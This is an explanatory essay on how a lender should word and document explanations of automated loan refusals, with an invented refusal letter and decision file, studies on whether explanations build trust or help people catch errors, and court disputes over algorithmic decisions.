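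The advice is easy to follow when a lender describes what it has already done, because it knows what it did. It is harder to follow about the future, since the lender can't know whether the applicant will get a loan next year. The lender can then state a condition instead of a possibility:

| Vague wording | Clearer wording |
|---|---|
| "Your payment history may have affected your score." | "Without the missed payment, you would have scored 46 instead of 26." |
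| "We may use data from third parties." | "A credit bureau gave us your payment record." |
| "You could possibly qualify at a later date." | "With no missed payment and two years at your address, you would have 50 points, which is enough under our present rules." |
| "It may be possible to request a review." | "If you ask, an employee who can overturn the decision will review it." |

Sometimes a writer uses "may" because they are unsure, and deleting the word doesn't make the claim more certain. If staff can only estimate how much income counted, they shouldn't present the estimate as a fact. They can report a test whose result they know, such as the score after they changed the income and reran the application.

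### The letter to the applicant

The invented lender could write:

> We have refused your loan application. A computer system made this decision, and no employee has looked at your case.
>
> You needed 50 points and scored 26. Three facts lowered your score: your income, a missed payment, and the short time you have lived at your current address. The missed payment lowered it most.
>
> We would have approved the loan if you had not missed the payment and either earned at least €2,400 a month or lived at your address for at least two years. Changing only one of these facts would not have been enough.
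>
> A credit bureau told us that you missed a payment on 14 March 2025. We count a missed payment for three years, so we will stop counting this one on 14 March 2028. If you did make this payment, or if we have your income or address wrong, you can send us proof. We will then correct the record and score your application again.
>
> You can ask for a review even if all the facts are right. You can write to Anna Berg, who can overturn the decision, and tell her anything you want her to consider. You can also complain to the data protection authority or go to court. The next page shows how many points you lost for each fact and why we count it.

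The applicant learns in the first paragraph that nobody has looked at her case, which gives her a right to a human review in the EU. The lender can't assume she knows about this right. In a survey of 1,480 Dutch residents that the Dutch authority published in April 2026, nearly two in five did not know they could ask for human intervention.

"The missed payment lowered it most" is a safe sentence here because it is true for all three reference applicants compared earlier. If the ranking had depended on the reference applicant, the writer would have had to name the one used or leave out the ranking.

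Most of the other details help her check or plan something. She can look up 14 March 2025 in her bank statements. She also learns the income she would need, whereas "a higher income" would leave her guessing. Because she knows the date in 2028, she can avoid paying for another application next spring. None of this comes from an attribution or a counterfactual search, so someone has to add it from the lender's own rules and records.

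The letter leaves out the five extra points for having both a low income and a missed payment, because she can understand the result without them. They belong on the second page, which has to list the points for each mark and justify each one. Górski quotes guidelines, endorsed by the European Data Protection Board, under which an organisation should explain why it considers each category of data pertinent. For the address, the lender might write, "In our past loans, people who had recently moved repaid less often." If staff cannot truthfully write such a sentence, the lender needs to change the rule rather than the letter.

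The letter names Anna Berg because a reply to a general mailbox may not reach anyone who can change the decision. In October 2026 the Dutch authority reported on 29 debt collection agencies, some of which used AI and information from social media to estimate whether people could pay. According to Metro's *Privacywaakhond waarschuwt* (2026), board member Katja Mur said people need an employee "of flesh and blood" who can account for the decision. The authority also wants the agencies to map the data they process and explain clearly to debtors how they use algorithms. An agency that takes data from social media should name that source in its letters, since few people would think to check it.

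### The lender's file

If the applicant goes to court in two years' time, the lender may by then have replaced its model and lost the employee who ran the tests. It should therefore complete a file when it makes the decision. For this refusal, with the neural network that gives the same scores as the old formula, the file could contain:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Data | Income, missed payment and time at address, with the source of each and the date the lender obtained it |
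| Model version | Network 3.2, in use since June 2026, with a stored copy; approval at 50 points |
| Method | Reruns with every mark and every pair of marks removed; exact Shapley values |
| Reference applicant | Someone with no marks, who scores 60; the lender uses this reference for everyone |
| Tests | Without the missed payment, 46; without the low income, 41; without the short time at address, 30; the two pairs of changes in the letter, 50 and 56 |
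| Human review | None before the decision; if the applicant asks for one, the reviewer's name, what she read, her decision and her reasons |
| Known limits | The reruns hold everything else constant, although a new job can change both income and address; nobody knows whether refused applicants would have repaid |
| Letter | The text as sent, with the test or record that supports each sentence |

A colleague who did not work on the case should be able to take this file, run the stored model and get the same score, 26. If she gets a different score, the lender has stored the wrong version or described the wrong calculation, and should find this out before a court's expert does. If a language model drafted the letter, the file also needs the prompt, the model's full output and the reruns staff used to check its statements. For an ethics board, the lender should add the figures for all applicants.

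The entry on human review is easy to neglect. The Dutch data protection authority checked the country's tax office on twelve points and found that it failed ten. According to Metro's *Belastingdienst voldoet niet aan privacyregels, oordeelt waakhond* (2026), the office could not show meaningful human involvement in its algorithmic decisions. It also lacked adequate systems to record who looked at which data. Some of its employees may well have examined cases carefully, but without records the office could not prove it. A lender with good records could show how often its reviewers disagree with the system. If they never disagree, a regulator will doubt that they have any influence.

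### Explanations, trust and appeals

A good letter might reduce complaints. Researchers in Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had decided against them with the help of AI (UCD Smurfit School, *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*). One group got a general explanation of how the AI worked, another got an individual explanation of how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation.

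Participants rated their trust on a seven-point scale. With an explanation, their confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 to 4.22, and their emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60. Their intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 with the general explanation and to 4.33 with the individual one. These differences are large, but the title of the announcement overstates the result. The midpoint is 4, so people with an explanation were about neutral on reliability, still somewhat distrustful emotionally, and more inclined to appeal than not.

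The researchers attribute the effect to *procedural justice*, or whether people feel that a process treats them fairly. Feeling respected accounted for 61 to 72 percent of the relationship between explanations and trust. On this reading, the explanations did what they should. Courts owe people reasons, and a person who gets them has less cause to feel dismissed by a machine. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* distinguishes two reasons for letting people contest a decision, which are to help correct errors and to respect their dignity. Fewer appeals can also be good for everyone, since a hopeless appeal takes time and money. The Dutch authority likewise expects clear explanations to reduce unnecessary objections.

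The other reading is that the explanations would have persuaded people even if the decision had been wrong. The figures for appeals give this some support. A general explanation of how an AI system works doesn't tell someone whether it made a mistake in her case, yet it lowered the intention to appeal by 0.80 points, almost as much as the individual explanation did (0.93 points). Ellen Langer's photocopier experiment had a similar result.

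The published figures are consistent with both readings because they do not compare sound decisions with mistaken ones. The participants were also imagining a case in which they had nothing to lose. The question already matters in practice because judges in the United States, Taiwan and Malaysia use AI in sentencing, according to Trinity College Dublin's *AI and the future of judicial systems*.

A lender should take the second reading seriously, because it saves money when people don't complain and might mistake this for success. It could separate the two by giving some test readers a correct refusal and others a refusal that contradicts their papers, for example a letter about a missed payment together with a receipt for that payment. These invented results show what to look for, with 100 readers for each figure:

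| What the readers receive | Would contest the correct refusal | Would contest the mistaken refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal only | 50 | 50 |
| Letter A | 30 | 30 |
| Letter B | 30 | 80 |

Both letters reduce complaints about correct refusals by the same amount, but Letter A also reduces complaints that people should make. Letter B is better, even though it leads to more complaints in total than giving no explanation (110 instead of 100).

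### Whether explanations help people catch errors

Experiments with models that are sometimes wrong give less reason for optimism than the Dublin study. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had people estimate the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some participants saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions, and the formula used either two inputs or eight. Those who saw the two-input formula were best at predicting the model's output. But participants who saw a formula were worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information.

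Gagan Bansal and colleagues published a similar warning, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, the same year. Their participants judged whether reviews were positive and answered questions from a law school entrance test, with help from a model about as accurate as they were. The model's advice improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

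Later experiments give a better idea of when explanations help. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues argued in 2023 that people decide whether an explanation is worth the effort of checking. In their experiments with mazes, people relied less on wrong advice when the maze was hard to solve alone and the explanation made a wrong route easy to spot. In a 2025 experiment with 308 people, Sunnie Kim and colleagues found that a language model's explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on the incorrect ones when the model also gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

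None of these tasks closely resembles a loan refusal, because the participants had no personal knowledge of the apartments or the mazes. The applicant knows her own income and address, so she can check some things easily. The letter can help by giving the facts as the lender recorded them, with dates and sources. She has no similar way to check that a missed payment should take off 15 points, and a longer account of the arithmetic would not give her one.

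### Lawyers and physicians as readers

Professionals do not necessarily find technical explanations easier than applicants do. Górski argues that highlighted passages left lawyers unsure what to make of them because lawyers work with facts, evidence and chains of argument, and a highlighted passage is none of these. It may show where the software found something relevant, but not what follows from it. Tax lawyers in another study also found such explanations completely unlike the material they normally use.

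One remedy is to add instructions for reading the highlights, but Górski objects that these add another layer of bias because they tell the reader what to see. Górski also warns against mixing figures about a model with figures about a case. A model may give income half the weight overall, while a particular applicant is rejected because of her credit history. A lawyer who finds both figures in one report may think they contradict each other, so the lender should put them on separate pages and label each with the question it answers.

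The ten physicians whom Mansi and Riedl interviewed thought about explanations partly as evidence in a future lawsuit. All ten worried that doctors would rely on the system without thinking, which could amount to negligence. One imagined a doctor missing a heart attack by accepting the computer's diagnosis of acid reflux in a patient with chest pain. Yet most said they would disregard the system if it disagreed with them, because following it might expose them to more liability. An explanation is of little use to a doctor who always accepts the system's advice or to one who rejects it whenever she disagrees.

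For the physicians, too, the box labelled "explanation" was only part of the explanation. They combined it with the patient's record, colleagues' notes and clinical references. One said that if the system's reasoning left out a known risk of a drug, everything else on the screen would become suspect. Similarly, one wrong date could make readers distrust the lender's letter, even if the date had no effect on the score.

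Three of the physicians were unsure how to document their use of such a system. One feared that if a doctor wrote that they had rejected a recommendation because it did not match the guidelines, a lawyer might later ask which guidelines, and how well the doctor knew them. Loan officers could have the same fear and write as little as possible. The lender can reduce this fear by asking reviewers for a reason every time, including when they agree with the system. If reviewers record reasons only when they overrule the system, agreeing with it becomes the safe choice.

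Nine of the ten said they would read the patient's summary first and look at the AI's recommendation last, as a check on their own thinking. A lender could build this order into its review by hiding the score until the reviewer has noted her own view. The interviews were a small, exploratory study of an imaginary system, and doctors often misjudge their legal risk, so the findings show what such readers worry about but don't predict what a court would decide.

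### Can the reader predict a changed case?

The Dutch authority advises organisations to evaluate their explanations regularly and ask for feedback, according to Hogan Lovells. But people who say that a letter is clear may still have misunderstood it. A simple check is to give someone the letter, change the case and ask what the lender would decide. Researchers call this quality *simulatability*. Four questions are enough for the invented refusal:

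| Change to the applicant's case | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| The missed payment turns out to be a mistake. | Refusal, with 46 points |
| Her income rises to €2,500 a month. | Refusal, with 41 points |
| The missed payment is a mistake, and she has lived at her address for three years. | Approval, with 50 points |
| The missed payment is a mistake, and her income is €2,500 a month. | Approval, with 56 points |

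The reader answers each of the four questions with "refusal" or "approval". The correct answer is "refusal" for two of them and "approval" for the other two, so a reader who always says "refusal" gets half right. Someone who guesses at random has a one in sixteen chance of getting all four right. The lender should ask the same questions of people who have seen the refusal but not the letter, to find out how much the letter helps.

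Someone told only that the missed payment had the biggest effect will probably get the first question wrong. The letter above contains enough information to answer all four questions, but readers may still get some wrong. If several out of ten readers expect an approval in the first case, the lender should rewrite the letter, perhaps by moving "Changing only one of these facts would not have been enough" to the beginning.

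The correct answers have to come from running the model, not from the letter. The check then also exposes a letter that is clear but false, because readers who understand it will make wrong predictions. But in the apartment experiment, people who could predict the model well were no better at noticing its mistakes. The lender therefore needs a second exercise, such as the letter that conflicts with a receipt, to find out whether readers can spot an error.

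### Three disputes in court

A Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after seeing a COMPAS report on his risk of reoffending. Loomis could not examine how COMPAS weighed its factors because its maker treated them as a trade secret. The state's supreme court upheld the sentence in *State v. Loomis* (2016). According to Górski, the courts accepted the lack of an explanation because there was a separate rationale for the decision. The supreme court also required written warnings with future COMPAS scores, for example that the scores rest on data about groups. Judges can learn the tool's limits from these warnings, but a defendant cannot use them to find an error in his own score.

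A year later, Houston's teachers had more success. Their school district used scores bought from a company in deciding which teachers to dismiss. The company used a secret method to estimate how much each teacher improved pupils' test results. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge allowed the teachers' claim about unfair procedure to go to trial, because they had no meaningful way to check that their scores were right. The district did not check the scores either, and correcting one teacher's score could change the scores of others. The two sides settled before trial, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores they could not verify.

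The cases differ mainly in how much depended on the score. The judge in Wisconsin had other reasons for the sentence, whereas a Houston teacher could lose her job because of her score. The invented lender's case is closer to the Houston one, since the lender's only reason for the refusal was the 26 points. An American applicant would have to rely on credit law rather than the Houston ruling, because the constitutional right to a fair procedure binds public bodies and not private lenders.

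In the third dispute, the system's owner had to explain it. Denmark's tax authority, SKAT, paid 4,170 dividend tax refunds between 2012 and 2015, worth about £1.4 billion. Traders had sold shares just before a dividend and delivered them just after it, which made it unclear who owned them and let two parties claim back a tax that only one had paid. SKAT sued for fraud in London and lost in 2025 (Dechert, *Ctrl+Alt+Deceit*, 2026). To win, it had to prove that it had relied on false statements in the claims.

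No SKAT employee had relied on the statements in the claims, because the employee who handled the claims did not have to analyse them. English law accepts that a computer system can rely on a statement without a human reading it, if its designers built it on the assumption that the people entering information were telling the truth. SKAT produced no evidence that its system was built this way. The system paid once someone had submitted a claim in the correct form, so people had exploited it rather than deceived it. The court called the controls "so flimsy as to be almost non-existent" and held that they had caused the losses.

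The law firm Dechert goes too far in concluding that the inadequacy of an automated system "will be fatal" to a claim of this kind. By Dechert's own account, a claimant with evidence of how its system was designed could still succeed. The Court of Appeal, which will hear SKAT's case in March 2027, may also take a different view.

The lender would face the same problem if an applicant lied to it. Suppose a man with a low income hides a missed payment, scores 50, gets the loan and does not repay it. The lender can show from its file that its model used the payment record, and that the true record would have given him 30 points and a refusal. Now suppose he lied only about how long he had lived at his address, and nothing else counted against him. The truth would have lowered his score from 60 to 56, and he would still have got the loan. The lender would then find it much harder to prove that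 the lie had led it to lend.
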